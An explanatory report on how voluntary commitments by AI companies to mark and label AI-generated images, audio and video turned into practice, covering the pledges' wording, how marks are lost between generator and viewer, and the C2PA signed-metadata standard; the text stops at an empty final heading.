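# How voluntary pledges to label AI-generated content became deployed practice

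## How a label reaches a viewer

Labelling AI-generated content means telling people that an AI system made or altered a picture, recording, video or text. The company that runs a model puts a machine-readable marker in each file the model produces. Other software, usually on a social media platform, checks for the marker and, if it finds one, shows the viewer a notice. Seven large AI companies promised in 2023 to mark their models' output, and in August 2026 the European Union began to make much of this process a legal duty.

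The Biden administration brokered a deal in which seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to build mechanisms that let users tell whether sound or images came from an AI system. This was one of the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported the deal for the Associated Press on 21 July 2023 in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*.

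Companies that pledge to label AI-generated content are promising that viewers will know what is AI-generated, but much of what happens between the model and the viewer is outside the model owner's control. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency, divides this process into creation, publication and consumption, with different people and firms acting at each stage. Google owns a large platform as well as models (YouTube), as do Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft (LinkedIn), while OpenAI mostly depends on platforms that other companies run.

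### The basic terms

A mark is a machine-readable sign, invisible to people, that content came from an AI system. Since May 2026, OpenAI has put two different marks in the files of pictures made in ChatGPT, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A label is a notice for people, such as the words "Altered or synthetic content" that YouTube has attached to some videos. Viewers learn nothing from a mark that no one reads. A label can also appear on a file with no mark, because the uploader may disclose that they used AI.

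Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. Content made without AI can have provenance too, such as a newspaper photograph with a photographer's name, a date and a note about cropping.

Such information can be stored as metadata in the same file as the picture, sound or video, the way a phone saves the time, location and camera settings with every photo. For AI-generated content, the best-known kind is Content Credentials, signed metadata that follows an open standard from the industry coalition C2PA.

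A watermark is embedded in the content itself, in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. Some watermarks are visible, like the logo across a stock-photo preview. AI companies rely more on invisible ones, above all SynthID, a family of watermarks that Google DeepMind developed and other companies have adopted.

A detector is a tool that checks content for a particular mark. Anyone with a personal Google account can upload a clip to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. The app scans the picture and the sound separately and reports which segments contain the SynthID watermark. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the app recognises SynthID only in the output of Google's own tools, although other companies now use it too. A separate website covers more companies. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple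 to follow.

### One video, from the model to a phone

Suppose someone asks Gemini Omni, Google's video model, for a short clip of a tornado moving towards a real city.

The model's owner has to act first, because if it adds no mark, everyone who handles the clip later has to guess from how it looks or take the uploader's word. Google adds its SynthID watermark to every Omni video, according to its *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the video version of SynthID with an earlier model, Veo. It covers every frame, so even a short excerpt should contain it. Google also attaches C2PA metadata. A visible Gemini logo used to be compulsory, but since August 2026 users have been able to turn it off, except in countries such as China where the law requires it, according to TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026).

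Next, the user, who has made no pledge, downloads the clip, perhaps trims it or records it off the screen, and uploads it somewhere. These steps can destroy marks even if the user doesn't mean to deceive anyone. OpenAI warns that metadata can be lost through uploads and downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots. Watermarks are more durable. Google expects SynthID to remain detectable in most cases after rescaling, recolouring or compression, though a long series of alterations may make it undetectable.

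The user can also disclose the AI use directly. On YouTube, they do this by answering one question in the upload form. The rules in *Disclosing use of GenAI content* require disclosure for the tornado clip because the scene looks realistic but never happened.

Then the platform re-encodes the upload, converting it into new files in several sizes for different screens and connections. Metadata carries over only if the platform's engineers have arranged to copy it. Often they have not, sometimes for a good reason. NIST points out that many platforms strip at least some metadata to protect privacy, since it can reveal where and when someone took a picture. The platform can still label the upload if it reads the metadata before discarding it. But viewers can then no longer inspect the metadata, and anyone who saves the file from that platform and posts it elsewhere passes on a copy without it.

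A platform can find only the marks it looks for. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the news-industry standards body IPTC, describes images from Meta AI that Instagram recognised as AI-generated but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had put its mark in a standard metadata field, and IPTC concluded that the other three platforms were not examining that field. The tornado clip is more likely to be recognised on YouTube, which Google owns. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) describes a detection system designed to read both C2PA metadata and SynthID. If the user posts the same file to TikTok, Google does not control whether TikTok looks for either mark.

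When a platform finds a mark, its own rules still determine which content gets a label and where the label goes. YouTube does not require disclosure for a beauty filter or for a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. In May 2026 it moved the label for realistic AI content directly below the player, or onto the picture itself in Shorts, its short-video format (YouTube, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026). Some platforms have disclosure rules but little means of enforcing them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that eight of 14 platforms with rules on disclosing AI content gave creators a labelling tool and showed viewers a label.

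Last, the viewer has to notice the label, understand it and believe it. The literature review in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites several studies in which labels informed people and others in which people were confused about what the labels meant. Viewers also have little to check a label against, so they may not recognize a wrong one. In the experiment behind *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers labeled both human-made and AI-generated faces and found no evidence that participants could reliably tell the two apart from the face alone.

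AI labels can also affect how people see unlabelled images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts, some with AI labels. Seeing labelled images made the unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic, an effect about one-fifth the size of the label's direct effect. This is a drawback of partial labelling, because when a platform labels only half of its AI content, the other half may gain a little credibility.

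### Where the chain can break

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested these steps with a video made in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Reporters confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, but it did not mention AI, and viewers had to click to open the description to see it.

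With a single clip, the test cannot show how often labelling fails. It does show where it can fail after the company that made the promise has marked the file. OpenAI had no means of making any of the eight platforms keep or read its metadata. It could have done more at its own end, though: the Post also noted that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials. (OpenAI has since decided to close Sora, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported.)

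Every step has to work, so fairly good performance at each one can still produce a poor result. The process can be divided into five steps: the generator marks the file, the mark survives, the platform reads it, the platform shows a label, and the viewer notices the label. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, viewers would notice a label on about a third of AI videos (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

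Those numbers are invented, and real failures are less random. A platform that does not read a certain kind of metadata will miss it in every file. For its 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, the news site Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos. It found that labelling depended on a combination of the tool that made the content, the device used to upload it and the platform. Systematic faults like these are more hopeful than random ones because engineers can find and fix them, but the fault is often in software that belongs to a different company from the one that made the promise.

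### What each method can convey

OpenAI uses metadata and a watermark together because metadata can hold details about who made a file and how, while a watermark holds much less but is more likely to survive a screenshot. Visible watermarks and user disclosure need no detector, so they are the easiest to understand but also the easiest to leave out.

| Method | What a viewer can learn | How it disappears |
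|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Which company signed the file, which tools made or edited it, and often the history of edits | The platform strips it on upload, or a screenshot, resizing or format change drops it |
| Invisible watermark | That a particular company's AI made or altered at least part of the content, once someone runs the right detector | Many alterations in a row weaken it; very simple images and very small edits may never have carried one |
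| Visible watermark | At a glance, that an AI tool made the content | The user switches it off, crops it out or pays for a plan without it |
| User disclosure | Whatever the uploader states, including AI use that left no mark | The uploader skips the question or lies, or someone reposts the clip elsewhere without the statement |

An empty result from a detector is harder to interpret than a positive one. When OpenAI's public checker finds neither metadata nor a watermark, it reports no conclusion, because the file may have lost them. Google tells Gemini app users that if an image or video has no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not make it, though another company's might have. OpenAI's approach is safer, and Google's claim is too strong, because Google says on the same help page that repeated alterations can hide the watermark.

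### Timeline

The EU dates below concern the AI Act, whose Article 50 requires marks on AI-generated content and, in some cases, labels. The dates come from the European Commission and two law firms' notes, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

- **21 July 2023:** Seven AI companies make their voluntary commitments at the White House.
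- **14 May 2024:** Google DeepMind extends SynthID to text and video.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **October 2025:** Indicator carries out its first audit of AI labels on five platforms.
- **May 2026:** YouTube begins to label AI-generated videos automatically.
- **19 May 2026:** OpenAI adds SynthID to its images and previews a public checker.
- **10 June 2026:** The Commission releases the EU's voluntary transparency code in European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).
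- **27 July 2026:** The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, enters into force.
- **2 August 2026:** Article 50 begins to apply.
- **5 October 2026:** OpenAI announces that it is extending its provenance work to text in the EU.
- **2 December 2026:** The transition period ends for generators that were on the EU market before 2 August.

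## What the companies promised

The seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. The fifth, a single paragraph, concerns AI-generated content, and the others cover topics such as security testing and research on bias. Governments and companies reused parts of the fifth almost word for word in two later international pledges.

### The White House commitment, clause by clause

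The companies promised "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". This did not include text, although ChatGPT, the product that had made generative AI famous, wrote text. Some accounts described a broader promise. DW's *AI*, a report by the German public broadcaster, listed text among the things the companies would watermark, but also quoted a White House official who mentioned only audio and visual content. The White House's own summary in September 2023, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also left out the limit: companies would make sure users "know when content is AI-generated". The full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), still covered only audio and visual content.

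The limit meant that Anthropic, which sold a text-only model when it signed the pledge, could keep the marking promise without marking anything. In November 2024, Anthropic (2024) still described Claude's output as text-only and said on its transparency page that it was keeping up with developments in watermarking.

The promise also covers only some models. Under the White House's July 2023 text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market. For images, the text gives OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as an example of a model to exceed. Every generator already available to the public was therefore exempt, as was any later one that fell short of the 2023 frontier, such as a small, cheap image model. The text gives no example for sound or video, so a company launching a voice generator would have had to decide for itself whether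 the product was powerful enough to count.

The starting point is also odd, because companies agreed to mark the output only of in-scope systems introduced after they have developed their watermarking system. Read literally, the commitment allows a company that takes five years to build a watermark to release unmarked generators during that time. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise to "develop and deploy" in the commitment's heading, but the text sets no deadline for developing the watermark.

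Content is exempt if people can readily tell it from reality, or if it is designed to be readily recognisable as the output of a company's AI, such as the default voice of an assistant. YouTube later adopted a similar exception for its labels, so a video of someone riding a unicorn needs no disclosure there. The exception makes more sense for labels than for invisible marks. A label on an obvious cartoon takes up screen space and tells viewers nothing new, whereas viewers don't see an invisible mark, and a company that marks everything never has to judge which pictures look real.

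Companies could use provenance data, watermarking or both, so metadata alone would satisfy the pledge, even though uploading a file often removes it. The pledge requires the mechanisms to be "robust", which might rule out the most fragile methods, but it doesn't define the word or include a test for it. In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight platforms. OpenAI had put Content Credentials in the video, which arguably met this part of the pledge, but only YouTube showed viewers any disclosure.

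The mark "should include an identifier of the service or model", but it need not identify the user. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that a mark on a faked recording of a politician would show which company's tool made the recording and not who ordered it. The pledge's introduction mentions content "altered or generated by AI", while the fifth commitment covers only AI-generated content, so it is unclear whether a company would have to mark a real photo in which someone had used AI to swap one face.

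Each company also promised to develop "tools or APIs" for checking whether a picture or recording came from its own system. (An API is an interface through which other software can use a service.) The companies committed more firmly to these tools than to the identifier, writing that they "will" develop them, but they did not promise to make them public. Each tool also needs to recognise only its own company's output. A viewer usually doesn't know which model made a suspicious clip, and so would have to try one company's tool after another. The pledge had no deadline for the tools, and OpenAI previewed its public checker in May 2026, nearly three years after signing.

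To deal with the problem of many separate systems, the companies pledged to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", on a common technical framework for distinguishing AI-generated sound and images from those that users make. They did not name a framework or say whether they would adopt one.

### No deadline, auditor or penalty

The companies named no one to check their work and accepted no penalty for breaking their commitments. Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023), lawyers at Allen & Overy, concluded three days after the announcement that probably no one could enforce the commitments directly, because they were neither a statute nor a regulation.

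Without an auditor, outsiders had to ask the companies about their progress. In December 2024, 17 months after Amazon signed the pledge, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked Amazon's press office for a statement on the company's progress (Brennan Center, 2025).

The largest gap for viewers is that no company promised to show them a label. Google, Meta and Microsoft owned large platforms when they signed, but the fifth commitment concerns the output of their AI systems and does not require a platform to read a mark or display a notice. TikTok, Snap and X did not sign. The word "users" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the people who see a picture on social media or the customers of the AI tool, who already know where the picture came from because they asked for it.

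The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but they did not specify whose regulations. It is debatable whether the pledge lapsed in August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply, or continues in countries that have no such law.

### Andrew Ng's test

A week after the announcement, Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed judging the whole voluntary approach by the watermarking promise. He argued in *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!* (2023) that most of the commitments were vague enough for the White House and the companies to declare success while doing little beyond what they already did. He singled out watermarking because people could measure it. The companies had skilled engineers and regularly shipped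 products, so in his view lack of ability would be a poor excuse for failing to deliver.

Ng also explained why an AI company might not want to keep its promise to add watermarks. A business that uses a language model to write its marketing may not want readers to know, and search engines might rank AI-written pages lower. If only one AI company adds watermarks, it could lose such customers to a rival that doesn't. That pressure weakens if all the major companies add them, which is a reason for the government to seek a joint promise.

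He suggested looking back after three or six months and sorting the companies by what they had done:

- built a robust watermarking system;
- built a weak one that is easy to get around, for instance by paying for output without a watermark;
- built nothing that identifies AI-generated content.

Ng made an allowance for open-source systems, since users can edit the software and switch the watermark off.

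Ng's test is a good one, though it fits the pledge less well than he supposed. His example, marketing copy, is text, which the companies had not promised to mark. The pledge has no deadline or grades, so he had to supply both. Because he graded watermarks, a company could reach the top grade without any viewer seeing a label. Still, anyone with the right detector can check whether a generator marks its files, and it is hard to think of a comparable check for a promise such as prioritising research on societal risks.

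### Later signatories and the change of administration

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They accepted the same wording on marks and checking tools, but their commitments apply to models more powerful than the company's own best model at the time, whereas the July commitments apply to models more powerful than the industry's best. This is stricter for a company behind the frontier, because its next model could be covered without being the best in the industry.

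Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Neither Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, nor Elon Musk's xAI is on any of the three lists of signatories.

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia clearly said they would. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with the government or developing AI responsibly, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A refusal to comment is weak evidence that a company has changed its plans, especially in the weeks after an election. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings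 Institution expected safety and compliance to become lower priorities, while Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledge covered.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This ended binding requirements such as the duty to share safety test results with the government (Bloomberg Government, *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*). The companies' earlier, separate pledge did not end with the order. But the Biden administration had called the commitments a bridge to government action, and Trump had now withdrawn the main federal action that followed them.

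In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still followed them and was working on a fix, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The episode shows how weakly a pledge like this binds a company, since a signatory could remove the public record of its promise, by accident or otherwise, and it took a watchdog to notice.

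By July 2026 Claude could also speak, and Anthropic had changed its explanation about watermarking. It now said it was preparing to comply with the applicable laws by their deadlines.

### Wider promises about marks

In October 2023, the governments of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Action 7 of the code calls for "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms, where technically feasible", so that users can identify AI-generated content. It is not limited to sound and images, so it also covers text, at least where marking text is feasible. The sentence about the identifier is nearly the same as in the White House pledge. The code goes further than the pledge in saying that checking tools should be for users, but it is weaker in requiring developers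 only to "endeavor" to build them.

In the code, the G7 also encouraged developers to use labels or disclaimers so that people know when they are "interacting with an AI system". That wording fits a notice in a chatbot better than a notice under a video in someone's feed. Under action 10, the G7 encouraged developers to help write international technical standards, including ones for watermarking.

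The G7 governments wrote the code for organisations to endorse if they wished, so no company signed it when the G7 published it. Some companies endorsed it in their own statements, such as Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. The governments also promised to develop proposals for monitoring whether organisations followed the code. The White House text had included no such promise.

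The Seoul commitments brought in companies from more countries. On 21 May 2024, 16 organisations agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine had already signed the White House pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and xAI. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

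These companies again promised mechanisms that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. The wording matches the heading of the White House commitment but omits the details under it. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes no identifier, checking tool or requirement that the mechanism be robust. The promise appears in a list of current best practices before the numbered commitments, and the companies' promise to report publicly on implementation covers only the numbered ones.

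The Seoul commitments may also exclude the products that matter most for labelling, because they cover only "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A company could reasonably argue that a dedicated image or video generator falls outside this definition because it performs one kind of task. The Seoul commitments expanded the list of signatories more than they strengthened the pledges.

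### What the platforms promised

The platforms made their main joint promise at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, in a year when more than 40 countries were due to hold elections. Engadget's *Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others agree to combat election-related deepfakes* listed 20 original signatories. They included Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, Snap, X and Google, which owns YouTube, as well as developers such as OpenAI, Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* later listed 27. This was the first document signed by both many of the companies that embedded marks in AI-generated content and many of those that could read them.

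*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) mostly concerns convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively imitate candidates or election officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. But developers also agreed to work "toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic AI-generated content in general. The accord does not apply to research models or to models mainly for business customers, which leaves room for gaps like the missing Content Credentials in Sora's developer version.

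Platforms agreed to "seek" to detect deceptive election content, for example by reading identifiers that AI companies attach under open standards, or by letting creators disclose their use of AI at upload. They would also seek to address any they found "appropriately", which could include providing context on realistic AI content so that "it is clear it has been AI-generated or manipulated". This is the closest any of these joint pledges comes to promising a label, but labels are only an example of what a platform "may" do, so a platform could honour the accord without ever showing one.

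The companies committed to these steps only "through 2024". The Brennan Center criticised the pledges as entirely unenforceable and said they included no way to measure progress. Signatories did report on their own work between February and September 2024, company by company, in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*. Adobe, for example, cited its role in founding C2PA.

About a week before Munich, Meta, Google and OpenAI announced their own plans to start labelling AI-generated content with the C2PA standard, as Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation* reported. OpenAI could mostly just mark its files, whereas Meta and Google could also show labels on their own platforms.

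The joint pledges differ most in what they offer on labels:

| Pledge | Marks | Checking tools | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023; 7 companies, later 16 | Provenance data, a watermark or both for sound and images from new, more powerful systems, unless the content is obviously artificial | Each company will develop a tool or API for its own system's output | No promise |
| G7 code, October 2023; open to endorsement | Reliable mechanisms for AI-generated content of any kind, where technically feasible | Developers should try to build tools for users | Governments encourage notices that tell people they are interacting with AI |
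| Munich accord, February 2024; 20 companies, later 27; through 2024 | Developers work toward machine-readable information in realistic audio, video and images | No promise of a public checker; companies explore ways to share tools with each other | Platforms may add context to deceptive election content that they detect |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024; 16 organisations, later more | Unspecified mechanisms for audio or visual content, frontier systems only | No promise | No explicit promise |

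## Signed metadata and the C2PA standard

When seven companies promised the White House that they would work on a common technical framework for identifying AI-generated content, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) already had a candidate. It had released the first version of its standard in January 2022, 18 months before the pledge. Microsoft had helped found the coalition, and at least five of the other six companies have since joined its steering committee or signed files with the standard.

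### How software makes and checks a credential

A Content Credential has three parts, which C2PA (2025) calls the assertions, the claim and the claim signature. Assertions are statements about the file. C2PA defines 20 standard ones and lets companies add their own, but it requires only two: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding, which ties the credential to a particular file.

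The hard binding relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, the function named in C2PA's *FAQs*, produces a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. The generator hashes the file, leaving out the bytes that hold the credential, and writes the result into the credential.

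The claim then ties the assertions together, and the generator signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate that identifies the key's owner.

But anyone can make a certificate with "OpenAI" written on it, so a checker needs a way to identify trustworthy certificates. C2PA therefore keeps a trust list of certification authorities, the organisations that issue certificates to approved products. An approved generator's certificate must lead back to an authority on this list, and approved checkers must consult the same list, according to *Trust lists* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard.

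When someone opens the file in a checker, the software does roughly the following:

1. It computes the file's hash again and compares the result with the hash in the credential.
2. It uses the public key to confirm that nobody has altered the claim or the assertions since the signing.
3. It traces the certificate back to the trust list and checks that the certificate was valid when the generator signed.
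4. It reads the assertions and shows them to the user.

When a signing certificate expires, the credential becomes invalid, even if nobody has altered the file, unless the signer obtained a time stamp. The time stamp comes from a trusted authority and shows that the signed file existed at a certain time.

Newspapers and camera makers also use Content Credentials for real photographs, so a platform that put an AI label on every file with one would mislabel a lot of journalism. The relevant field for AI labelling is digitalSourceType, which is attached to an action in the list. In its implementation guidance, C2PA gives the example of an AI-generated video whose "created" action has the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia in this field. The value comes from a vocabulary that IPTC maintains and means that a trained model generated the content.

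A single value works badly for a real photo in which someone used AI to replace one face. C2PA's July 2026 guide, *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content*, covers a separate AI disclosure assertion and a way to record which regions of an image AI has modified.

The core standard records the product that made or edited a file, not the person who used it. It can also hold inputs such as the prompt, but OpenAI leaves out the prompt and any details about the user or their organisation. This is consistent with the White House pledge, which did not require marks to identify the user.

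### One picture, three files

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded railway station and downloads the original file. A checker finds one credential in it. The hash matches the file, the signature traces back to OpenAI through the trust list, and the "created" action has the value for AI-generated media. The checker can report that OpenAI's software signed this exact file and recorded it as the output of a model.

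The user then crops out the left half of the station in an editing program that supports the standard. The program checks the existing credential, makes the crop and adds a second credential to the file. The new credential lists two actions, opening the original and cropping it, and identifies the original as the "parent" of the new picture. It also contains a hash of the cropped picture and is signed with the editing program's own certificate.

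A checker finds a valid signature from the editing program, along with OpenAI's older credential. It can no longer test OpenAI's hash, because half the pixels used to compute it are gone, so it has to rely on the editing program's record that OpenAI's credential was valid when the program opened the file. The value that marks media as AI-generated may appear only in the older credential, so a platform that reads just the newest one could miss it.

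An editing program that does not support the standard may discard the credential or leave the old one in the changed file. If the old one remains, the hashes no longer match and the checker reports a problem. C2PA notes that someone can later open such a picture in supporting software and sign it again. The new signer then implicitly vouches for the crop, although no software recorded it.

Finally, the user takes a screenshot of the cropped picture. The phone saves the screen image as a new file, with no credential from OpenAI or the editing program. A checker finds no credential, the same result it would give for an ordinary screenshot.

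C2PA has an optional remedy called durable Content Credentials. The company stores a copy of the credential in an online repository and marks the picture with an invisible watermark that identifies the copy. A checker that finds the watermark in the screenshot can look up the missing credential. If there is no watermark, the checker can search by fingerprint, a set of properties computed from the picture itself, but C2PA recommends that a person review those matches because they are approximate.

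The remedy works only if someone runs the repository, the company stores a copy there and the checker can find it. C2PA does not prescribe a central repository, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how checkers should find the right one.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature is good evidence that a particular company's product signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but it is not evidence that the scene is real. If a photographer points a signing camera at a screen showing an AI-generated picture, the camera will sign the photo and correctly record that a camera took it. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that provenance alone cannot tell anyone whether content is true.

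The signature's reliability also depends on the security of the product. Nikon revoked all its C2PA certificates after a user showed that one of its cameras could be used to sign images fraudulently, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

Readers can also infer too much from AI companies' credentials. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that a credential from its model Claude indicates that Claude processed a file, possibly only to convert it to another format. OpenAI similarly warns that its marks alone do not show how much of a file its tools generated or edited. A platform that treated every file signed by an AI company as AI-generated would therefore misclassify some, so platforms need to check the recorded actions as well as the signer's name.

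C2PA is also cautious about files without a credential. It answers "Maybe" in its explainer to the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" That answer is about right while adding credentials remains optional.

### The conformance programme

A trust list is useful only if it is hard to join. C2PA introduced the idea of an official list in version 2.0 of the standard in January 2024, but for more than a year it relied on an unofficial list it maintained internally. In June 2025 it launched a conformance programme with formal rules for generators, checkers and certification authorities.

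According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a company seeking approval for a product signs a legal agreement with C2PA, submits evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff. C2PA publishes a list of the products it accepts. An accepted generator can then obtain a certificate from an authority on the official trust list. Companies may use the standard without applying, but their products cannot get these certificates.

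The programme began with two security levels, and each certificate records which one the product reached. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. That article compares the programme to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification, which give buyers some confidence that devices from different manufacturers will work together.

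The first approvals may have been based largely on what companies told C2PA about their own products. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk given shortly before the launch, describes an initial focus on self-assertion.

The switch to the official list also affects older files. C2PA set 1 January 2026 as the date it would freeze the interim list and stop adding new certificates. If a company signed a picture under the old system while its certificate was valid, the picture still counts as valid under the old rules. But checkers don't have to accept those rules, so one checker may approve a picture from 2024 that another does not.

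OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it had become a conforming generator, and argued that this gave platforms a trusted way to read, preserve and pass along its metadata. Platforms now have one less reason to ignore the metadata, since they can confirm the signer through a public list, but OpenAI's conformance does not require them to check it. C2PA approves individual products, so a company with one conforming product can still sell others that do not sign their output.

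### From news photographs to AI output

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which makes technology for secure photo capture, founded the coalition on 22 February 2021 to combine the technical work of two projects (C2PA, 2021). The Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, gave creators a way to claim authorship of their work. Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC, attached signals to news content so that audiences could check its integrity.

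This history helps explain why the standard is an awkward fit for AI labelling. A newspaper wants its credential to stay on its photograph, and a signature prevents a forger from passing off another picture as the newspaper's. But someone who wants people to believe an AI-generated picture is real only has to remove its credential, which a signature doesn't prevent.

C2PA is a project under the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared technology projects. By September 2025, C2PA had more than 300 participating organisations, institutions and individuals. An 11-member steering committee governed it, and a technical working group open to all members wrote the specifications by consensus. Anyone can use the standard without a licence fee, though certification authorities may charge for certificates.

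When the White House announced the pledge in July 2023, Microsoft was the only one of the seven signatories on C2PA's steering committee. Four more joined within 14 months, according to C2PA's announcements: Google in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. The pledge may have encouraged them, but 2024 was also a year of major elections and growing concern about deepfakes, so it is hard to tell how much the pledge contributed.

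Platforms have a more uneven history with the coalition. Twitter joined in May 2021 but is not among the steering committee members that C2PA (2024) listed when Meta joined. TikTok moved from ordinary membership to the steering committee in July 2026.

In 2024, OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 image model, and it later extended them to its newer image model and to Sora. By late 2026 it was adding them to images from ChatGPT and its API, and to PDFs exported from supported tools. Its audio carries SynthID watermarks but no Content Credentials. OpenAI also excludes API models it plans to retire soon, including the image models gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. This is a reasonable way to save engineering time, but customers can keep producing images without the current marks until OpenAI retires those models.

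Google also uses C2PA metadata to record that Gemini's images are AI-generated, but Google and OpenAI use different versions of the specification. IPTC reported in 2026 that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's metadata but not Google's more complex form.

Adobe and Microsoft had backed the standard from the start. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* lists the Leica M11-P and the Nikon Z9 as cameras that can record a picture's history from capture through edits in supported Adobe apps. Microsoft also distributes other companies' models, which complicates its position. Anthropic adds credentials to files that Claude creates through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI developers, but OpenAI tells customers who use its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud that watermark coverage varies and to ask Microsoft for details.

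The camera maker Sony joined the steering committee in March 2022, and its cameras can write C2PA signatures. Nikon (2024) announced Content Credentials for its Z6III in October 2024 and planned to release the function to some news agencies first. Signing photographs does not label AI content, but it could make labelling easier in the long run by letting photographers show that a disputed picture came from a camera.

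Anthropic adopted the standard much later than OpenAI, partly because Claude long produced only text. Anthropic now attaches signed credentials when Claude generates supported file types such as PNG and JPEG. It also does this for models released before August 2026, some of them several generations old, and offers a free tool for checking the files. Some platforms that sell access to Claude do not provide the credentials because they do not offer Claude's file-generation features.

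Anthropic describes these marks as part of its commitments under the EU's transparency code, which calls for signed metadata. It applies them worldwide, so a file Claude makes for a user in Brazil can carry a mark that Anthropic added largely because of European law.

By February 2026, C2PA claimed more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. This figure counts organisations, so it gives little idea of how much AI-generated content carries a credential when it leaves the generator.

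### Sora's missing credentials

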